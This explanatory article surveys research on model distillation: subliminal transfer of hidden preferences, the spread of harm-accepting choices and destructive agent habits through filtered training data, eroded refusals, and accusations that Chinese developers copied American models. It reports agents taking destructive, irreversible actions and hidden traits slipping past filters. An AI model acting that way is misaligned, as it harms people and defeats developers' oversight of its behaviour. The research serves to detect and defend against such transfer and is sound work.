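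A student can also give its teacher's name as its own. A language model has no way to look up which company built it, so it predicts the answer to "Who are you?" like any other. If the training text includes "I am ChatGPT, a model trained by OpenAI", the student learns to write that. The developer can prevent this by removing such answers or replacing the name. A model can also pick up the name in pretraining, because ChatGPT's answers appear all over the web. A false name is therefore weak evidence of copying.

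### Preferences passed on through lists of numbers

In 2026, Cloud, Le and colleagues described in *Nature* a kind of transfer they call subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often than before training.

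In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per student. They could not repeat the original GPT-4.1 tests because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for that model. Their control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. In one case, a Qwen2.5-7B control named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers to questions about politicians, while a student whose teacher preferred Trump named him in about 78%.

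Most results were less dramatic. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals, and preferences transferred less well through lists of chess moves than through numbers. Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect with any preference. Training also reduced the share of Qwen's answers that gave only one animal's name, as requested, from about 99% to about 50%.

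A simple statistical classifier could barely tell apart ordinary number lists and those written by a teacher model that favours pandas. After training on this task, it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The student may pick up the topic more reliably than the teacher's opinion of it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of teachers that loved crimson named it their favourite colour 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of teachers that hated it. Yet both kinds of training moved the students' internal representations of unrelated images towards crimson by a similar amount.

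The effect also depends on details unrelated to the preference. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". They trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves and measured how often the students' answers mentioned wolves, against a baseline of 8.9%.

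| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

A developer who tested the student under a different prompt could easily miss the preference, and a user who changed the prompt could remove most of it. These students were trained with LoRA at rank 32 (the rank sets how many parameters LoRA adds). The effect weakened at much lower and higher ranks and vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters.

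### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the transfer. According to the summary in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), one small enough training step on any teacher output, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

A simplified version is short. Let δ be the small change that gave the teacher its preference, starting from parameters it shares with the student. Let J be the matrix of slopes of the model's outputs with respect to those parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. A step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

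δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher.

Suppose a teacher and a student start as the same model, with only two parameters, a and b, both set to zero. The model's owl score, 2a + b, measures its preference for owls, and its number score, a + b, determines which numbers it writes. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a to 0.2 and b to 0.1, which gives it an owl score of 0.5 and a number score of 0.3. The student trains only to match the number score, which raises a and b equally, to 0.15 each. Its owl score is now 0.45, or 90% of the teacher's. If the student were a different model whose owl score was a − b, the same training on numbers would leave that score at zero.

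The theorem does not predict how much of a preference will transfer, and real training takes many steps. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed. A teacher that has only been given a prompt still has the same parameters as the student, so most of the experiments above need a further explanation.

### The steering-vector explanation

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. As a model reads text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can push the model towards a topic or mood. Blank and colleagues recorded a model's activations with a prompt about loving cats and with a neutral prompt, then used the average difference as the teacher's vector.

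They found that training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they reversed the corresponding change in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared.

On this account, the vector makes the model favour cats and also slightly shifts its choice of numbers through accidental connections inside that particular model. The student learns the vector because it helps to predict the shifted numbers, so it also picks up the preference for cats. This would also explain why preferences for some animals fail to transfer. In Qwen, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the model favour those animals, and students did not acquire the preferences.

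Blank and colleagues, who mostly studied prompted teachers, acknowledge that the vector does not account for the whole effect. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that students imitated a steering vector when their teachers had been steered with one, but not when their teachers had been prompted. The two studies measured their vectors differently. Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from requests to describe an animal, which may not capture the effect of a prompt about loving that animal.

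Their other experiment fits both accounts. They added the same random noise to the parameters of teacher and student, which made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the numbers carried the preference through a meaningful association, such as nine for a cat's nine lives, the noise should have weakened the transfer.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that five tokens in a teacher's list accounted, on average, for 67% of the difference that the teacher's preference for owls made to the list's log-probabilities.

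### Transfer between different starting models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether a shared start is necessary. They used small base models whose developers had varied the random initial parameters and the order of the pretraining text. They trained students on numbers under many settings and counted the runs in which the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

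| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

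Transfer occurred more often than expected by chance in every row, so the teacher and student don't need to start from the same model. But the typical gain between unrelated models was tiny, and the strongest cases often followed training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter model, so subliminal learning can occur without LoRA. Blank and colleagues had found none when they fully trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so full training may still offer some protection at that size.

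On-policy distillation passed a preference for bears from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The preference can pass even if no text mentions bears, because the teacher's probabilities include one for "bear" at every position. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, almost no preference passed from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one.

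### Choices about human welfare

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied a more realistic case than a harmless liking for owls passed on through random numbers. Using 22 short scenarios, they trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid such risks. These copies and the unaltered model then answered science and engineering questions, showing their working. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that all three versions could solve, and trained students from other model families or generations on them.

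The students were tested on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between pursuing its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The figures show how often each model avoided the harm.

| Model | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Qwen3-32B teacher itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
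| Granite 4.1 8B student | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The students' choices followed their teachers', although the training text was about science and entirely correct. The gap between the two Qwen students was 28 points. A Ministral student showed the same order, but transfer was weaker and less consistent when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with Mistral teachers. The students of harm-avoiding teachers also gave up more of their objective when no person was at risk, so they had partly learned general caution.

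Tang and Yen looked for the signal at divergence tokens, the positions where the two teachers would have written different words. These made up about 2% of the text and were mostly ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of the loss cut the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not consistently reduce the gap. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the effect.

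Safety training after distillation helped only partly. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised harm avoidance from 31.0% to 39.3% in the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher, and to 52.1% in the Qwen student of the unaltered teacher. The corresponding Granite students reached 65.5% and 72.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data lowered harm avoidance to below 8% in all four students, so a developer can't assume that safety training worked without testing the result.

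These teachers had strong attitudes because Tang and Yen gave them opposite training. Two ordinary commercial models may differ less, so their students may differ less too.

### Agents and filtered runs

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found a similar effect in agents. Their teacher tended to take destructive, irreversible actions. They recorded it doing harmless tasks, discarded every run that mentioned such an action and trained a student on the rest. On ambiguous tasks where a safer action was available, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% before training.

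Some of that rise came from the form of the training text. The teacher wrote short plans that immediately committed to one action, and a control student trained on similar plans from a harmless teacher reached 6.9%. When the agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect, 33.9% of the student's attempts ended in irreversible damage, compared with 11.2% for the control and 6.4% for the untrained model.

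The size of the effect is very uncertain, because three training runs of the main experiment gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. A Qwen student of a Llama teacher averaged 25.5%, up from 16.2% before training, but one of its three runs gave 3.6%, so the evidence for transfer between model families is weaker here than in *Imprinting*. The students still obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything in nearly every case.

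Dang and colleagues could not find what passed the habit to the student. A second model checked the filtered runs and removed 1 of 1,200, which did not reduce the transfer. The original filter may have been part of the cause in the smaller models, because it discarded 39% to 84% of the teacher's runs and so changed which tasks remained.

If the text looks clean, a developer can examine the changes in the student's parameters instead. Egan and colleagues train copies of one model on several data sets from the same teacher and look for a change that is nearly the same in all of them. They divide the average change in each direction by how much it varies, which in full is

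û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the parameters and S measures its variation between data sets. Suppose three data sets move the student by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along a hidden preference and by 2, 4 and 6 along a useful skill. The skill has the larger average, but dividing by the variance gives 150 for the preference and 1.5 for the skill. The developer can then exaggerate that direction and read what the model writes. Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences this way without knowing them in advance. The method always returns some direction, however, so the developer still has to judge whether it represents a preference at all.

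### Refusals after reasoning training

The 2023 imitations learned to refuse because their training text contained refusals. Reasoning data sets consist mostly of mathematics, code and science, so they contain few requests that a model would refuse. In Tang and Yen's experiment, the students that learned problem-solving from the unaltered Qwen3-32B refused harmful requests less often than it did. The teacher complied with 4.5% of the harmful requests in a test called HarmBench, while its Qwen2.5-7B student complied with 21.0% and its Granite student with 9.0%.

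Reasoning training could also weaken the student's existing refusals. Tang and Yen cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless text can erode safety training, and that safety training can depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer. A student trained to reason learns to start with its working, where it might once have started with "I'm sorry". Some loss is therefore plausible, but a developer would have to compare the same student before and after training to measure it. The preference training that Tang and Yen applied afterwards cut compliance to 7.0% for Qwen and 0.5% for Granite, with little change in accuracy on science questions.

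### Tracing a student to its teacher

The habits a student picks up can also help identify its teacher. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, replace each word in a model's answers with its part of speech, so that "check the answer" becomes verb, determiner, noun. They count runs of three to five of these labels and build a profile of each possible teacher from the patterns that distinguish it from the others.

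A student may resemble a teacher only because that teacher writes in a common style, so their method, SCOUT, corrects for this:

Z = (student's distance from the teacher − other candidates' average distance) / spread of those distances

For example, suppose a student's distance is 0.30 from teacher A and 0.28 from teacher B. If the other candidates average 0.45 from A and 0.30 from B, both with a spread of 0.05, the scores are −3.0 for A and −0.4 for B. The lower score suggests that A is the teacher, although the student is slightly closer to B.

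Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models that other developers had made by further training two of DeepSeek's small Qwen students, mostly with reinforcement learning or similar methods. SCOUT identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all 12, with either mathematics or conversation prompts, and did not identify it as the teacher of the two original Qwen models, which had not yet been distilled. A rival method that compares token probabilities with an earlier copy of the student also identified all 12 on mathematics, but at most 4 on conversation. All 12 had the same teacher, so the test gives little evidence of whether SCOUT can tell similar teachers apart. Jang and colleagues expect successive versions of one model to be hard to distinguish.

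Agents have recognisable working habits too. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) reduced coding agents' runs to sequences of actions such as searching, editing and testing. A classifier matched a new run to the right agent 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. One of the agents was a Qwen model trained on runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The distance between its pattern of actions and its teacher's was about half the distance between other pairs of models, and both were unusually likely to create a file and then immediately run a test. Models released at about the same time also resembled one another, so similar habits alone do not prove that one model learned from another.

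## How much AI developers gain by copying their rivals' models

American companies and officials accuse several Chinese developers of training their models on a vast number of answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini. The evidence that Chinese developers use such answers is strong. But nobody has published a measurement of how much the answers improved any leading Chinese model. Some people think they provided a useful head start, while others think they are the main reason China has nearly caught up.

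### The accusations

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company of manipulating the OpenAI API to reveal hidden reasoning traces, according to Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter. In early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported copying campaigns by Chinese companies. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) calls Anthropic's account the most detailed.

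According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic later made larger claims about Alibaba, which develops Qwen. SCSP, an American policy group, gives the figure from Anthropic's June disclosure in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, and The Jerusalem Post gives the September figure in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

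| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | When | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reported February 2026 | Reasoning, grading answers, inoffensive replies on political topics |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reported February 2026 | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | reported February 2026 | Coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |
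| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | Training data for Qwen |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding the figures could count some exchanges twice. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) gives a total of nearly 200 million exchanges for all the campaigns in Anthropic's September report.

Anthropic linked the accounts to companies through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

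These records are better evidence of who sent the prompts than of how the senders used the answers. Anthropic inferred the purpose from patterns such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. Ordinary use, such as writing code with Claude, also produces exchanges. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified its counts. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting China's access to advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

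The US government followed with its own accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers an April warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the "core" of their development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation.

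Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek collected answers between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, and they date R1 to early 2025. But they also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as teachers, which came out in August and September 2025 and so could have contributed only to later versions.

### The replies

China's Commerce Ministry called the September accusation groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on it. The ministry argued that developers everywhere use distillation, including American companies that have trained on Chinese models (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chen and Li, writing in the state-run *Global Times*, also object that the agencies published no evidence.

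TechInformed reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's allegations or to requests for comment. At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they could act against intellectual-property theft, according to a US official quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

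### What Chinese documents show

That article reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Alibaba researchers, for example, described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training text in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In the government documents, officials encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but they do not tell companies to copy American models.

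A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query. A Chinese team can ask an American model a hard question once, keep the answer, and train on it many times.

These documents are good evidence that the practice is common, because Chinese researchers and companies wrote them themselves, but they contain little information about its effect. One documented case includes scores from before and after training. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) selected about 5,000 mathematical answers distilled from OpenAI's o1 models and had GPT-4o mini translate them into Chinese. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

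| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planning requests from Auto-J, rated by experts | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Planning requests from LIMA, rated by experts | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| ChineseFactEval, general questions | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| ChineseFactEval, questions with a false premise | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Average of three safety tests | 94.3 | 93.0 |

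The largest gains were in three experts' ratings of answers to 100 requests. Raters can favor answers for their thorough manner, as the 2023 imitations of ChatGPT showed. Factual accuracy did not improve, and on one test it fell by more than six points. Huang and colleagues found that the student model sometimes produced made-up search results as if it had used a search engine.

Huang and colleagues also trained a separate mathematics model, which solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. They emphasised that this beat o1-preview, which solved 12, but a difference of one problem could easily be due to chance. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the teacher was a different model, o1-mini, which solved 21. Huang and colleagues give no score for the mathematics model before training, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap to o1-mini the training closed.

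### How much text the exchanges could supply

Lambert turned Anthropic's February figures into a rough amount of training text. He left out DeepSeek's small share and assumed that each of the other 16.4 million exchanges had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens:

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

Lambert rounded this figure to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set, which he helped build, has about 20 billion, so the exchanges could have supplied 8 to 20 times as much data. He thinks this could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

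The total depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, it would be 16 billion tokens, less than Olmo 3's set. Agents make the count harder because they usually resend the earlier conversation with every request. If an agent makes 20 requests and each adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, counting the whole conversation each time gives 210,000 tokens, or 10,500 per exchange, but only 20,000 of those tokens are new text.

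The estimate also assumes that all the text was used for training. Lambert says most distillation uses a large amount of a model's output to clean and refine existing data, which yields a small amount of good training text. Under his assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times as many as Olmo 3's set. Alibaba is unlikely to have fine-tuned a model on that much text from Claude. More likely, the exchanges were shorter or Alibaba used many of them in other ways.

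By the same method, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only about 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. A small dataset can still have a large effect, since s1 improved greatly after training on 1,000 examples. But by 2026 DeepSeek could produce such examples with its own reasoning models, so it had less to gain from Claude's answers.

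### The dispute over the size of the effect

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic makes a slightly weaker claim, that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The three security agencies infer that the companies must depend on the data they collect because they collect so much of it, by such elaborate means. But a company might make that effort for data that saves it a few months, or that costs less than the alternatives.

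Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate that distillation gives Chinese companies a boost but is unlikely to be the main factor.

Lambert and Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argue that the effect might be limited because a teacher's answers mainly give a model its first examples of a skill, and reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts then produces most of the improvement. Millidge says that a rival's answers are unsuitable for that later stage. A developer has to build varied tasks and reliable checks itself, and Millidge considers these the harder problems at that stage.

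Lambert thinks the teacher's answers help most when a model enters a new field, as he explains in *How distillation is used today*. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American models are far ahead. A developer could collect some physics prompts, have an American model answer them and fine-tune its own model on the answers, but it would then have much more work to do. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a developer may not need the newest Claude or GPT.

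Millidge adds that American companies also buy worked answers, but from human experts, through firms such as Scale and Mercor. Chinese developers could hire their own experts if they lost access to American models, but he thinks they prefer models because experts are slower and more expensive. Millidge's own company, Zyphra, also trains on other models' answers, so he is defending a practice it uses.

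This account makes sense for large models, but the evidence on smaller ones supports it less. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student gained far more from R1's answers than the same base model did from reinforcement learning alone. An early lead may not last, though. In the AceReason experiments, reinforcement learning removed most of the difference between two students. Both had learned from R1, so the result does not show how a model without a teacher would have compared.

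Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large effect. First examples could add little to a model's final score and still save its developer months of work. The official's claim is about the gap between countries, which allows a more exact definition:

share due to copying = (gap without copying − actual gap) / (earlier gap − actual gap)

According to SCSP, the American lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests, shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. Nobody has measured how large the lead would have been in January 2025 without copying. If it would have been 8 points, for example, copying explains 5 of the 23 points lost, or 22%. Copying explains more than half of the loss only if the lead would have been above 14.5 points.

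The timing fits poorly with the official's view. Most of the narrowing in the American lead came before the earliest campaigns the agencies named, which began at the end of 2024. The lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, although the agencies describe many campaigns that year. Earlier copying may have escaped notice, and American models were improving too, so the timing does not rule out a large effect. SCSP itself warns that the benchmark scores cannot separate gains due to distillation from those due to China's own engineering.

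The agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3. Anthropic confirms one case of illicit distillation from a model of the Fable or Mythos class in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). This is evidence that someone collected such data, but not that the data improved K3.

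### Evidence that could settle the question

The most direct test would be to train the same large model twice, with and without the rival's answers, and then put both versions through the same reinforcement learning. An advantage that appears after fine-tuning may shrink during reinforcement learning. Many of the experiments on small student models compare scores before and after training on a teacher's answers, but no developer has published this comparison for a leading model.

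Millidge's closest example is DeepSeek's early version of R1, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Its score on AIME 2024 was within two points of the finished R1's. This is good evidence that a strong base model doesn't need a teacher's reasoning traces at that stage. But the early version started from V3's base model, and the agencies allege that DeepSeek trained V3 on American models' answers. The web text used in pretraining also contains many answers from ChatGPT. Millidge similarly doubts that Microsoft could have removed every reasoning trace from the training text of a recent model that was meant to learn reasoning from scratch.

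Comparing developers is easier but less reliable. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax but makes some of China's best models. If copying from Claude were decisive, one would expect DeepSeek's models to be weaker than those of the other two. But DeepSeek may have used accounts that Anthropic did not find, and the agencies say it also copied GPT, Gemini and Grok.

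Unfamiliar tests could show whether a model has learned a general method or only the kinds of task its developer copied. Chinese models may lag on CritPt because they have had less to copy there. The lag would fit equally well with Chinese developers having put less work into physics, or with Lambert's claim that they tune their models more closely to popular benchmarks. Stronger evidence would come from checking whether a Chinese model catches up on a new test soon after an American model becomes good at it, and whether the Chinese developer had collected answers in that field.

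A lasting loss of access to rivals' models would be the best natural experiment for measuring how much copying helps. If Millidge is right, progress would slow only a little, and if the US official is right, the gap should widen. No such loss has happened so far. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but resellers spread requests over so many accounts that banning one has little effect, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once. Chen and Li mention that US export controls temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, but a short interruption would not show much, since developers could keep training on answers they already had.

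Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, study how much distillation contributes. It could run the controlled comparison on open models at a moderate scale. So far, the evidence that distillation helps, especially with smaller models and new skills, is stronger than the evidence that copying is the main cause of China's progress.

### Terms of service and the law

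OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Breaking these terms is a breach of contract. Lambert recalls that academics and open-model builders worried about such terms in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded during 2024, and no company has taken action against the smaller developers. Huang and colleagues cited OpenAI's terms as a reason for not releasing all of their work.

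Training on a rival's answers is not in itself a crime, and Sokhansanj finds most claims of theft weak under American law:

| Legal basis | How it applies to distillation |
|---|---|
| Copyright | Distillation does not copy the model's code, and an AI system cannot be the author of its answers |
| Patents | Training on answers does not by itself use a patented method |
| Trade secrets | Ordinary answers are available to any customer, so they are hard to call secret |
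| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Breaking terms of service is generally not enough, but evading a ban with false identities might be |

A trade secret claim would be stronger if the developer had obtained hidden reasoning traces. Sokhansanj saw no evidence of this in July 2026, but Lambert believes that developers get reasoning out of closed models, and Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. A trace that Claude reconstructs on request may differ from its original reasoning, so a court would have to decide whether the developer had obtained anything secret.

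American companies also copy one another's models. Sokhansanj cites Elon Musk's testimony that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this. The dispute with China is therefore mainly about scale, fraudulent accounts and the evasion of regional bans.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by training on answers from an open-weight model whose licence allows it. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, used Alibaba's open Qwen3 models as teachers, and the OpenThoughts project used QwQ-32B. Chinese developers can also use American open models. The agencies list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI released that model for anyone to download, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to train on its answers.
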